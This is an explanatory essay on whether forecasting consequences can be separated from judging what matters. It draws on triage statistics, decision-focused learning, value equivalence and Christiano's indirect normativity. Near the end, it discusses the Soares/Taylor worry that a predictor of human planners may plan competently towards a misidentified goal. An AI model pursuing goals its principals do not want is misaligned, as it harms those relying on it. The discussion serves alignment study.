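# Value-laden prediction: can forecasting consequences be separated from judging what matters?

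## What is claimed, and the ideas it rests on

Value-laden prediction is the idea that nobody can forecast an action's consequences well without relying on a judgement about which consequences matter. It has no founding text. Versions of it appear in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), decision theory, machine learning and the philosophy of science, and people in these fields often mean different things by it.

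Suppose a city's main hospital plans to use software in triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. The software will suggest an urgency level for each patient, and a nurse will accept or override it. Before voting on funding, the council asks an analyst for "the consequences". A complete list would never end. It would include changes in waiting times and in the number of heart attacks that staff catch late. For similar tools in family doctors' practices, *AI Triage in Primary Care* adds delayed diagnosis, needless escalation, staff who trust the software too readily, and patients who have no easy way to use it. The list would also include changes in the wear on the floor tiles, the coffee kiosk's takings and the position of every air molecule in the waiting room. The analyst will leave out the tiles, but what justifies that, and could something with no stake in the hospital have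 chosen the same consequences?

The analyst is a *predictor*, meaning any system, human or machine, that takes a situation or a proposed action and gives probabilities for what follows. A *purely factual predictor* has no goals about outcomes, and people design and judge it only by how well its probabilities match the facts. A category, threshold or choice is *value-laden* when nobody can settle it reliably without information about what someone cares about. (Philosophers of science use the word more loosely. Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, applies it to a field of research that values other than truth influence, and influence is a weaker thing than need.)

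Some of what the analyst has to predict itself depends on values. A *value-driven system* is one whose output depends on what its members or designers want, such as a nurse, the council, or an AI built to serve patients. A *human-built setup* is an arrangement that people design to produce an answer or outcome they will rely on. Suppose the councillors cannot agree, so they give a panel of residents and doctors the hospital's records and six months to deliberate, and promise to adopt its verdict. The panel is both a human-built setup and a value-driven system, so forecasting its verdict differs from forecasting the length of the queue.

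### Five claims

The *approximation claim* is that a predictor with limited capacity must choose which details to get right, and that the best choice depends on what the prediction is for. The analyst could model the queue hour by hour or model rare and dangerous conditions closely, but she lacks the data and computing time to do both.

The *modelling claim* applies only to value-driven systems. It is the claim that a predictor must get such a system's values right to predict it usefully, because errors about values do more harm to a prediction than other errors. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, 2026) evaluated triage software in three US emergency departments where nurses made the final decisions. If the modelling claim is true of such places, a forecast that gets the software right but the nurses' priorities wrong will be very inaccurate.

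The *category claim* is that the boundaries of words such as "harm" or "important side effect" depend on values and not on physical similarity, so nobody could find the right line for "harm" by examining the patients alone. Studies of triage errors show how much definitions can matter. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found four real-world studies, with rates of undertriage (giving a patient too low an urgency) from 2% to 17.2%. The study with the lowest rate counted a missed urgency only if it could have led to harm. In the study with the highest rate, the software undertriaged 151 of 877 patients, but the researchers classed 856 of the 877 assessments as safe, so at least 130 patients were both undertriaged and classed as safely assessed. When Alamoudi and colleagues re-sorted the data from three of the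 studies at one common threshold, the disagreement between them shrank but did not disappear, which suggests that definitions explain some of the spread. This does not establish the category claim, because definitions can also differ by convention, as metres and feet do.

The *reporting claim* is that, once the forecasting is done, someone must choose which predicted consequences to mention and in what terms, and that this choice depends on values. After the rollout that Levin studied, visits rose by 9.6% and revenue by $15.4 million. The operating margin (revenue minus costs) rose by $12.6 million if one counts costs as a hospital manager does, with 70% of them fixed however many patients arrive. It rose by $0.9 million if one assumes, as policy analysts commonly do, that each visit costs the same average amount. Levin and colleagues, who include staff of the tool's maker, argue that the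 policy convention understates what the tool is worth to a hospital. An analyst with room for only one figure has to choose between them, though the choice doesn't depend on values alone, because how costs respond to an extra patient is partly a question of fact.

The strongest claim is the *inseparability claim*, that no intelligence can find what is relevant in a complex world without values of its own. Heylighen (2026) makes it in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describing values as "relevance filters". On this view, an agent that first built a complete, value-neutral model of its surroundings and then worked through every implication before acting would never finish. Heylighen thinks language models cope because they have absorbed human values from human text, so the claim depends heavily on what "of its own" means.

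One of these claims can be true for a question when another is false, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose the hospital requires its nurses to follow the software, and the council asks only how long the queue will be. The answer then depends on arrivals and treatment times. A mistake about what nurses care about would not affect the forecast, so the modelling claim is false for this question. The approximation claim is still true, because a small model may have to predict either Friday nights or Monday mornings more accurately at the expense of the other.

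If the analyst had a computer of unlimited power that traced every patient minute by minute without error, she would no longer have to choose which details to get right. Yet if the council asked how many patients the change would harm, she may still need to know whether an extra hour of pain counts, so the category claim can hold where the approximation claim does not apply. A statute could reverse the situation by defining harm as death within thirty days. Any clerk could then count the cases without consulting anybody's values, but someone would still have to decide whether the summary should lead with deaths or with waiting times.

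The inseparability claim can be false while the other four are true. Imagine a program that wants nothing at all, to which the council hands a written list of its priorities. If the program can sort the consequences by that list, values have entered the forecast at every point where the four weaker claims require them, and none of them belongs to the program. (Heylighen's argument puts in doubt whether such a program could make sense of the list.)

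### Values as facts and values as a standard

"The nurses here dread missing a stroke more than they dread a crowded waiting room" is a claim about some nurses. It is true or false, and an observer can test it by recording when they override the software and in which direction. "Missing a stroke is worse than crowding the waiting room" gives a standard for weighing errors, and whoever adopts it will build and grade forecasts accordingly. A predictor can be certain of the claim about the nurses without having any view on which error is worse.

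Much of the disagreement over value-laden prediction is about whether a forecast needs values only as facts or also as a standard. A purely factual predictor can learn values as facts, the way it learns anything else, but if the forecast also needs a standard, somebody has to supply it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI system that would separate forecasting consequences from judging what matters. The scheme would convert most training text into records of which source claimed what, and when. The system would then treat a goal someone expresses as evidence to explain, and the hope is that it would not adopt that goal itself. It would forecast other agents' plans and deceptions but be "disinterested", meaning that it would have no stake in which outcomes its forecasts bring about. The paper specifies requirements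 for the conversion but gives no finished algorithm, so for now it argues only that such a predictor is possible.

The same value can be a fact used in forecasting and a standard used in judging. In trauma care, the American College of Surgeons recommends a limit of 5% on undertriage, and *Trauma team activation and triage of severely injured patients* reports that a Stockholm hospital far exceeded it. The College's trauma committee is much more tolerant of overtriage, which means calling out the trauma team for patients who turn out not to need it. *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark* gives the acceptable range as 25–50%. The two percentages have different denominators, so comparing them doesn't show how much overtriage the College would accept to avoid one case of undertriage. Someone forecasting which hospitals will fail a College review treats these limits as facts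 about surgeons, while an engineer who tunes triage software to meet them uses them as a standard.

Expected utility is the usual way of turning such a standard into arithmetic. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how good it is by someone's lights. The expected utility of an action *a* is then the sum, over every possible outcome *o*, of its probability times its utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

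The predictor supplies P. U has to come from whoever is choosing, or from whoever they are choosing for.

Changing U can reverse the ranking of two triage systems without changing any probability. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments* covered 5.3 million visits, and *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* gives its error rates as 3.3% undertriage and 28.9% overtriage. Suppose a replacement halved overtriage, to about 14.5%, and doubled undertriage, to 6.6%. If a correct decision scores 0 and either error scores −1, the existing system has an expected utility of −0.322 per patient and the replacement −0.211, so the replacement ranks higher. If undertriage scores −10 instead, the existing system has an expected utility of −0.619 and the replacement −0.805, so the existing system ranks higher. The ranking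 reverses once undertriage counts for more than about 4.4 times as much as overtriage.

People who build forecasting models usually express the same information in reverse, as a *loss function*, which assigns a number to how bad each prediction error is, or how bad each action based on a prediction is.

### Wishful thinking and self-fulfilling forecasts

Using values to decide what to forecast carefully is different from wishful thinking. A mayor who has staked a career on the triage software, and who talks its chance of success up from 60% to 80%, is letting a wish change a probability. If a mayor instead pays for a better estimate of missed strokes because strokes matter to her, her values decide where the effort goes, and the estimate can still come out high or low. Wishful thinking can often be caught by checking *calibration*, that is, whether the things a forecaster calls 80% likely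 happen about 80% of the time. The same check may find nothing wrong with the second mayor's forecasts, since a forecaster can be well calibrated on any subject, important or trivial. The "honesty" that Bengio and colleagues require of their predictor excludes wishful thinking, because the predictor's answers must not depend on how desirable the effects of giving them would be. A predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong because it lacks data or computing power.

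A separate idea is *performative prediction*, in which a forecast changes what it forecasts. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) discuss it in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example, hypothetical but with realistic assumptions. A medical centre decides to reduce its use of palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer by reserving it for the patients expected to survive longest. Its model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose treatment are the ones it would have helped, and their survival gets worse. The model's predictions still separate longer-lived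 from shorter-lived patients at least as well as before, so anyone who monitors only that sees a success.

The problem there is causal, because the forecast alters the treatment and the treatment alters the outcome. This can happen even when nobody disputes the category being forecast, such as death within six months. An analyst who keeps her triage forecast secret until the year is over, so that it affects nobody, still has to decide what to include in it. Both problems can occur together. If the new software rates a patient as low-urgency, the patient may wait longer and get sicker, and the council may then argue about whether getting sicker in that way was a "harm".

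### Hume's gap and the orthogonality thesis

Much of this draws on David Hume's remark in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morality begin by stating what *is* the case and then, without notice, shift to what *ought* to be, a deduction that seemed to him "altogether inconceivable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading is that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises, which R. M. Hare and others endorsed as "Hume's Law". This reading depends on the assumption that no purely factual statement is itself evaluative, for which Hume gives no argument. On one more modest reading, people need feelings of approval and disapproval to discover virtue and vice, but once they have the concepts they can infer particular moral conclusions from facts about how a character trait affects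 observers' feelings.

On the logical reading of Hume's gap, "the software will send home forty patients a year who needed a doctor" does not entail "the city should refuse it". That conclusion needs a further premise about how bad the outcome is and what the city gets in exchange. But "most residents would refuse it on those terms" is a factual claim, which the analyst can investigate with a survey, just as she would investigate arrivals with a door counter. So a predictor can learn what people value without crossing Hume's gap. Getting from what they value to what is worth doing requires a premise from elsewhere about whose values count, and for how much.

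The *orthogonality thesis* applies a related separation to minds in general. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends, so an extremely capable system might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. The qualifier "more or less" is needed because a very simple system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is logically possible and leaves open how hard it would be to build a system with a particular goal. Bostrom draws support from Hume's view that belief and motive are separate, but the thesis could survive without it. For instance, an intelligent agent might have standing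 desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs moved it to do.

Heylighen denies that Bostrom's thesis applies to language models. If the thesis is right, though, a system could know in detail what the city's residents want from their hospital without wanting any of it itself. That would not show that a predictor can be purely factual. The thesis is that intelligence can be combined with goals of every sort, even counting sand. A predictor with no goals about outcomes at all is a further proposal that needs its own defence.

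## Which details a limited model should get right

Let *M* be the set of models the hospital's analyst could build, and let *L*(*m*) be the average loss from relying on model *m*, under a given loss function. Her best model is the member of *M* with the smallest *L*(*m*). The approximation claim is that when *M* contains no perfect model, changing the loss function can change which model is best.

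Suppose her model can track only one of two unrelated quantities, both measured in minutes. A is the average wait for minor injuries in a given hour, with a variance of 9 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). B is the average delay in treating suspected strokes, with a variance of 1. She tracks one without error and always predicts the mean of the other, so her average squared error on the other equals its variance. Under plain squared error, ignoring A gives a loss of 9 and ignoring B gives a loss of 1, so she should track A. Now suppose the council cares far more about strokes, and its loss function weights squared errors on A by 1 and on B by 100. Ignoring A still gives a loss of 9, but ignoring B gives a loss of 100, so she should track B, even though nothing about the hospital has changed. If her model had room for both quantities, it would make no error on either,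 and the two loss functions would no longer conflict.

She needs to know only a little about the council's values to get this right. Tracking B is better whenever errors on B count more than nine times as much as errors on A, so a council that weights them by 20 needs the same model as one that weights them by 2,000. Plain squared error doesn't avoid the question, because it gives the errors equal weight in whatever units she has chosen. If she records the stroke delay in seconds, its variance becomes 3,600, and plain squared error switches to favouring B.

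### Sharing out a limited number of bits

Real models seldom track one thing perfectly and another not at all. *Rate-distortion theory*, founded by the mathematician Claude Shannon, covers the general case, in which a description is too short to preserve everything about the original. The user supplies a distortion measure, which assigns a number to how bad each discrepancy is. The theory then gives the fewest bits that can keep the average distortion below a chosen level. Designers of audio compression, for instance, base their distortion measure on human hearing and discard sounds that listeners would not notice.

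If a quantity follows a bell curve with variance σ², the lowest average squared error achievable with *R* bits per reading is σ² × 2^(−2*R*), so each bit cuts the error to a quarter. Suppose A and B both follow bell curves and the analyst has a fixed budget of bits for the pair. Under plain squared error, she should spend roughly the first 1.6 bits on A, because until then A's error is larger, and split the rest equally. Under the council's weights, she should spend roughly the first 1.7 bits on B and split the rest equally. If her total budget *R* is more than 1.7 bits, the lowest loss she can achieve under the council's weights is 60 × 2^(−*R*). If she instead divides the bits according to plain squared error, the council's loss is 303 × 2^(−*R*), about five times as much. A bigger budget reduces both losses but doesn't change their ratio.

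### Forecasts judged by the decisions they lead to

In operations research, the study of decisions such as routing and stock control, people usually forecast the unknown costs first and then choose the option that looks cheapest. *Decision-focused learning* trains the forecasting model on the quality of the choice. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives the loss in a single case as:

decision loss = true cost of the option chosen on the forecast − true cost of the best option

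A perfect forecast has a decision loss of zero, and so does any wrong forecast that leads to the same choice. For example, doubling every predicted cost doesn't change which option is cheapest.

In Liu's example, a driver chooses between two routes. One always costs 1, while the cost of the other varies with conditions such as the weather, summarised by a single number *x*. The best choice switches at about *x* = 1. A least-squares model that fits the data well puts the switch at 4, so the driver takes the worse route whenever *x* is between 1 and 4. A model with a much worse fit puts the switch in the right place and gives nearly optimal decisions. Liu recommends collecting data with *x* between 0 and 2, because readings above 4 improve the fit but the right decision there is already clear.

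This advantage depends on the model being too simple to represent the truth. When the model can represent it, Liu explains, decision-focused training can be less efficient than ordinary training because it discards much of the information in the data. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which the true relation moves gradually further from anything the model can represent. The hypothesis was that ordinary training would win while the model could fit the truth, and that decision-focused training would win once the misfit was severe. The results supported a weaker version of this hypothesis, in which decision-focused training became "a competitive option" when the model was badly specified.

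*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a clearer gap in transportation problems. Every method used a linear forecasting model, while the true costs became increasingly non-linear. One method trained its forecasts together with the cautious decision rule that would use them. It always predicted costs less accurately than the other methods, but it made better decisions whenever the true costs were non-linear. The closest alternative also used a cautious decision rule but did not fit its forecasts to that rule. In a linear test case, the two performed about equally well, much as the analyst's conflict disappears once her model can represent both quantities.

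### Value equivalence

Hospital decisions come in sequences, since today's choice changes tomorrow's queue. Reinforcement learning trains programs through rewards to act well over many steps. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) sets out precisely what a model may get wrong in such settings. A model here consists of the reward for each step and the probability of each next state, given the current state and an action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward expected from that state onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1.

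Programs can compute values by repeating a *Bellman update*. The update starts from any function *v* that gives each state a number, and replaces the number for a state with the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted number of the state that follows:

new *v*(state) = E[reward + γ × *v*(next state)]

With enough repetitions of the update, the estimates converge on the true values, whatever the starting numbers. Suppose a patient will become "stable", which has a value of 10 under *v*, with probability 0.7, or "critical", which has a value of 0, with probability 0.3. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the update gives 1 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) = 7.3. A false model in which every patient ends up "under observation", a state with a value of 7 under *v*, also gives 7.3, so the two models are interchangeable for anyone planning with this *v* alone.

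Grimm and colleagues call two models *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if both models produce the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets. Adding policies or functions can only rule out models. A second function that gives 1 to "under observation" and 0 to everything else would rule out the false model above, because no patient enters that state. Once the sets include all policies and all functions, only a perfect model qualifies, so a learner that cannot represent a perfect model has no model that qualifies.

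The paper also bounds how quickly the set of equivalent models shrinks as policies and functions are added. With *S* states, *A* actions, *m* suitably independent policies and *k* independent functions, the set has at most *S* × (*S* × *A* − *m* × *k*) dimensions. In a world with 68 states, four actions and four such policies, a model can be wrong in up to 15,776 dimensions without affecting the updates if there are ten functions, and in none if there are 68.

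A model should have to be equivalent to the real environment only for the policies and functions that planning will use. Maximum likelihood, the standard alternative, picks the model that makes the observed transitions most probable, regardless of how the model will be used. A three-state example shows the difference. A program earns 1 each time it enters state 1, and from states 2 and 3 it always returns there directly. In state 1 it chooses between actions *a* and *b*, and the better action is more likely to keep it in state 1. The available models have one adjustable number per action, and they force states 1 and 3 to be equally likely.

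| | *a* leads to state 1 | *a* leads to state 2 | *a* leads to state 3 | *b* leads to state 1 | Action that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | *a* |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | *b* |
| Value equivalence | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | *a* |

Maximum likelihood gets the probability of state 2 exactly right but halves the probability that determines which action is better. A planner who uses that model picks *b* and earns 0.625 per step in the long run, where *a* would earn 0.714. The value-equivalence method gets as close as it can to the probability that determines the better action, and a planner who uses it picks *a*. But its forecasts are terrible, because it gives probability zero to a move that happens 40% of the time and probability one half to a move that never happens. Its penalty would be infinite on the logarithmic score, a common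 measure that rewards a forecaster for the probability given to what actually occurs.

Grimm and colleagues compared the two methods on three small tasks. Four Rooms is a maze with 68 states in which one move in ten goes in a random direction. In Catch, which has 250 states, a paddle has to meet a falling ball, and in Cart-pole a moving cart has to balance a pole. The researchers collected a million transitions from random actions and restricted the models to different degrees, roughly by limiting how many independent patterns each could hold. Over 30 runs per setting, planning worked better with the value-equivalent models than with the ordinary ones in every Four Rooms and Catch scenario, and the gap was largest where the restrictions were tightest. The tasks are very simple, but the results are what we would expect from the approximation claim.

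### Proper value equivalence

In the 2020 version, the model builder had to choose a set of functions as well as a set of policies, and if the set of functions was too large, only a perfect model qualified. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) dropped the choice of functions. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value in the model as in the world. This amounts to comparing the results of infinitely many Bellman updates, whereas the earlier definition compared the results of one. Many false models meet this condition even when the set includes every policy, and an optimal plan in any of them is also optimal in the real environment. One such model of Four Rooms allowed diagonal moves, which the real maze forbids, but its errors balanced out so that every policy still had its true value. If the state includes something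 that never affects reward, such as the background of an image, the model can misrepresent it in any way and still meet the condition.

This freedom comes from holding the reward fixed, so a false model is harmless only for a limited range of things that someone might want. Suppose a model instead had to give every policy its correct value under every possible reward. One possible reward is 1 for each visit to a particular state and 0 otherwise, so a policy's value would be its expected number of visits to that state, discounted for delay. A model that gets those numbers right for every state and every policy must also have every transition probability right.

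The best-known program with a model of this sort is DeepMind's MuZero, which reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi. Its model is trained to predict rewards, values and which moves the program will favour, rather than the next board or screen. Grimm and colleagues showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, lowering MuZero's training loss also lowers an upper bound on how far its model is from proper value equivalence for its current policy. When they added past policies to the loss, performance across 57 Atari games improved by a small but significant amount.

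Related methods are called *value-aware model learning*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the intuition behind them as "the model should be wrong in ways that do not matter" for value. One such method uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one forecast into another. Somebody must first decide how far apart any two states are. According to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the distance between states reflects differences in value, minimising the Wasserstein distance is equivalent to minimising the worst error in value across a broad class of value functions. Without such a choice, the measure can mislead, as Liu shows with the two routes. Adding 5 to the uncertain cost wherever *x* is below 1 greatly changes the Wasserstein distance without changing any decision.

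Training on value can also favour an incorrect model over a correct one, a problem Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. Suppose a patient's next state is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. A correct probabilistic model draws 0 or 10 at random, and the usual loss compares the draw with what happened. Half the time they differ and the squared error is 100, so the average is 50. A model that always produces 5 has a squared error of 25 every time. Training therefore favours the second model, which has the right average but leaves out the risk. The remedy is to draw several outcomes from the model and subtract their variance from the loss.

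Voelcker and colleagues tested the corrected loss on 1,000 small random problems, and it gave the most accurate values except where the environment was nearly deterministic. With MuZero-style training, it also clearly improved control of simulated humanoids, though it helped less with simulated dogs. The trap would be serious for the hospital, because a council that fears disasters needs to know the spread of outcomes as well as the average.

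### When the reward changes

A model trained for one reward can fail badly under another. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) describes a toy world much like the analyst's two quantities. Each step moves an agent 1.5 units in one direction or 5 in the other, but the agent's model has a single number for both. Maximum-likelihood training sets that number to the average, 3.25. Decision-focused training, with a reward that depends only on the first direction, sets it near 1.5. This works well until the reward also depends on the second direction, where there are large penalties beyond a certain point. The model predicts a move of 1.5 units there, but the agent moves 5 and overshoots. The decision-focused model got much worse as the reward moved away from the one it was trained on, and the maximum-likelihood model generally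 did better.

Falling back on the ordinary maximum-likelihood model can also lead to poor decisions. Sharma and colleagues also used a simulator of chemotherapy for slow-growing brain tumours, in which the reward weighs tumour shrinkage against side effects. They allowed only linear models, which cannot capture the simulator's dynamics. The maximum-likelihood model led to poor treatment plans, even though its error in predicting drug concentration was only 0.142, compared with 3.936 for the decision-focused model.

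They proposed training one model on a range of weights that clinicians might want. Its error on drug concentration was 1.699, and it led to better plans than either of the other models when the weights changed. For patients limited to between four and six doses, its plans shrank tumours by about 35%, compared with about 20% for the plain decision-focused model. This training makes the model robust to changes in what people want, but only because a practitioner specified in advance how much those wants might vary.

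This robust model succeeds by overestimating the drug concentration late in treatment and when the concentration is already high. A planner that penalises high concentrations will therefore hold back the drug, which helps patients who tolerate side effects badly. In effect, training has built some caution about side effects into the model as an error about pharmacology. A doctor who asked the same model how much of the drug would be in a patient's body next month would get a wrong answer, with no indication of why. An analyst who gives such a model's outputs to the council as plain forecasts risks misleading it in the same way.

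Changing the plan can also expose gaps in a model, even if the reward stays the same. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The further a policy departed from those that had gathered the training data, the less accurately the learned models predicted its value, which limited how much planning could improve on existing behaviour. MuZero still performs well partly because its search favours moves that its policy is already likely to choose, where the model is more reliable. This is little help when a council wants to predict what will happen if the hospital does something it has never done.

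### From task reward to human values

"Value" in this literature means task reward, an exact number that a programmer supplies for each step and that everyone involved accepts for the experiment. Human values are rarely so precise or agreed upon. Sharma and colleagues note that clinicians have several objectives at once, that the right balance differs between patients and over time, and that practitioners may have only a vague idea of what that balance should be.

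The argument requires only a loss function, and the source of its numbers doesn't matter. If the councillors can say how much worse it is to misjudge stroke delays than waits for minor injuries, everything above applies to their values as it does to a game score. If they can't, the analyst may not be able to tell which model is best, but she will still build one, and it will be wrong about some things. A rough answer from the councillors is often enough, as with the threshold of nine in the two-quantity example.

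The promise of optimal plans carries over much less well, because it holds only for the reward as written. Suppose the council's stated weights leave out something it cares about, such as whether patients have privacy while they wait. If privacy doesn't affect the stated reward, a properly value-equivalent model can be as wrong about it as about the background of an image, and planning with the model would not reveal the omission. A maximum-likelihood model might be inaccurate about privacy too, but its training penalises errors on everything in the data, so it is more likely to contain some evidence of the problem. This is a reason to hesitate before fitting a model closely to people's badly stated values, even though the mathematics supports a close fit to their real ones.

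The result also has little moral content. The approximation claim requires only that somebody minds some errors more than others, so it applies to a delivery firm that wants to save fuel as well as to a hospital that wants to save lives. And the predictor can treat the weights as facts about the council, so the result doesn't support the idea that the predictor needs values of its own.

### Whether larger models escape the choice

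The claim assumes that capacity is scarce, but large general-purpose models have a great deal of it. Evidence from decision-focused learning suggests that the difference matters, since ordinary training does well when the model can represent the truth. In the two-quantity example, each extra bit halves the loss, so about 2.3 extra bits make up for ignoring the council's weights, and a large model could easily spare them. Size therefore weakens the claim when the list of quantities is short and fixed.

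But the real world contains far more quantities than a short list could cover. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated quantities, all equally variable, and the council cares about ten of them. A predictor that spreads its capacity evenly uses 99% of it on the other 990, so it needs 100 times the capacity to match a predictor that tracks only those ten. If the quantities include the position of every air molecule in the waiting room, no realistic amount of capacity is enough for a predictor that spreads it evenly. Similarly, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that researchers working on value-aware methods claim the methods' advantage over ordinary training grows as observations contain more dimensions.

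Language models don't in practice spend their capacity on air molecules, because they learn from text and people mostly write about things that somebody found worth mentioning. The training data therefore roughly indicates what matters to people, which is close to Heylighen's point that such models absorb human values. A user's question gives the model more of this information. If someone asks about strokes, the model can direct its computation there without its builders having chosen the topic beforehand. The training data and the question make the problem much less pressing than it is for a small model built from scratch, but only by giving the model information about what people care about, which a limited predictor needs according to the approximation claim.

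Extra capacity also can't make up for missing data. If only forty stroke patients have passed through the new triage system, a larger model still has only forty cases to learn from. If the hospital can't afford to keep more detailed records of both strokes and waiting times, someone has to choose between them before any forecasting begins.

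## Predicting people and the systems they build

A loss function can determine whether the analyst should track waiting times or stroke delays. Unlike those quantities, the panel of residents and doctors has aims of its own. The council has promised to adopt the panel's verdict, so if it had to act before the six months were up, it would want a prediction of the panel's decision. A bad prediction could commit the hospital to a policy that the panel would have rejected.

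Some alignment researchers have proposed building an AI around a prediction of this kind. *Indirect normativity*, Bostrom's term, means specifying an AI's values without writing them down. The entry *Indirect normativity* gives the example of referring to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of listing the values. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked out a mathematical version in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He didn't think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

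### Christiano's proposal

Christiano's definition has two main ingredients. One is a mathematical description of a particular person's brain, specified as whatever model an exhaustive search would find to explain a set of brain scans. The other is an idealised computer with unlimited power. The AI's goal is to maximise the number that the process would output if this person could use this computer for as long as they wanted. They could create pleasant surroundings, bring in colleagues by simulating other people or copies of themselves, and simulate whole worlds, including the one in which the AI acts. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a summary of the idea, Christiano explains that people who face a possible catastrophe should concentrate on avoiding it and leave the philosophy to someone "on a more relaxed schedule".

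*Indirect decision theory*, also by Christiano, gives a simpler version in which each possible action *a* gets a score:

U′(*a*) = how good Christiano would think *a* was if he had reflected under ideal conditions

The AI takes the action with the highest expected score. Christiano argues that actions may be easier to judge than whole possible worlds, and that the reflection needs to cover only what the AI could foresee. If a benefit is so obscure that the AI can't predict we would like it, that benefit can't affect the AI's choice anyway.

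Nobody carries out the deliberation that defines the AI's goal. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the goal to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which takes one line to define but is far too hard to compute exactly. The hope is that an AI can estimate the result of the deliberation, as people can. In Christiano's example, an AI that can reason about the definition as well as we can should conclude, without simulating any of the deliberation, that the process would score torture badly.

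A critic replying to *Formalizing value extrapolation* pointed out that an AI may be unable to work out what a precisely defined goal implies. Suppose the designers replace the brain scans in the definition with a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that is easy to compute from the scans but practically impossible to turn back into them. The definition now begins with a search for the scans that produce the code. It picks out the same goal as before, but an AI that can't recover the scans can't work out from the definition that torture is bad. Christiano had suggested that an AI could instead notice how well people predict one another, and borrow their models or ask them. The critic doubted that an AI could do this without already having a usable model of a person. That obstacle looks smaller now that language models learn so much about people from text, though the AI would then get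 its knowledge of people from the text and not from the definition.

### The argument from imperfect prediction

The case for saying that such a predictor needs values goes like this:

1. Nobody can predict the outcome of a long deliberation exactly.
2. So anyone who relies on a prediction of it must tolerate some errors.
3. Some errors barely change what the predicted output is worth, and others ruin it.
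4. The statistical size of an error doesn't show which sort it is.
5. So whoever sets the tolerance has to use information about values.

At least one critic of Christiano's proposal has come close to saying this. The critic worried that exact predictions might be infeasible, and that it is hard to say what makes an approximate prediction valid without having specified the goal in some other way.

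A simulated brain, like the one in Christiano's definition, is a good example. A brain is almost certainly chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until two runs no longer match, so no simulation will behave exactly as the biological brain would have done. Engineers can put up with a simulated person who has a thought half a second late, but not with one who has developed epilepsy or become a psychopath. By an "adequate" simulation, they mean something like this:

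the expected value of relying on the simulation is within ε of the expected value of relying on the biological brain

Here ε is a small margin. Although "adequate" sounds like a technical standard, applying this definition requires some idea of what the simulation is for and how bad its various failures would be.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose two programs predict the verdicts of panels like the council's. Program P is wrong in 5% of cases, always about something minor that causes a loss of 1 unit, so its expected loss is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 per case. Program Q is wrong in only 1% of cases, but always because it misidentifies the panel's goal, and each error causes a loss of 1,000. Its expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 per case, which is 200 times P's even though Q makes a fifth as many errors. Q would be the better choice only if each of its errors caused a loss of less than 5.

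A trial would probably favour Q as well. In 100 independent cases, Q has a 37% chance of making no errors, while P has less than a 1% chance. A council that chose between them based on their test results would usually pick the wrong one.

### Good planning towards the wrong goal

The example stipulates that errors about the goal are the serious ones. Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI alignment, discussed a reason to expect this. In Taylor's account of Soares's argument, a program could in principle predict a person who is making plans by learning a physical model of the person and simulating it, but this would take far too much computation. It takes less computation to work out what the person is trying to achieve and then plan towards the same thing.

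Taylor pointed out that such a program might be very good at planning but only mediocre at identifying the goal. It could predict people well throughout its training and then occasionally produce a competent plan for something the person doesn't want. She thought this made predicting planners more dangerous than recognising objects in pictures, where a mistake is usually just a wrong label.

Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher, wasn't convinced that building such a predictor would require understanding planning. Approximate models might be enough. He thought most of his own behaviour was roughly predictable from a model much simpler than his brain, and that a neural network could learn to predict planners without a built-in faculty for planning, just as it could learn to predict the weather without one for weather. Taylor replied that this was plausible for a minute of human thought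 but less so for two weeks. Someone working on a hard problem for that long keeps deciding which thoughts are worth having next, and a program that predicts their answer has to make similar decisions well.

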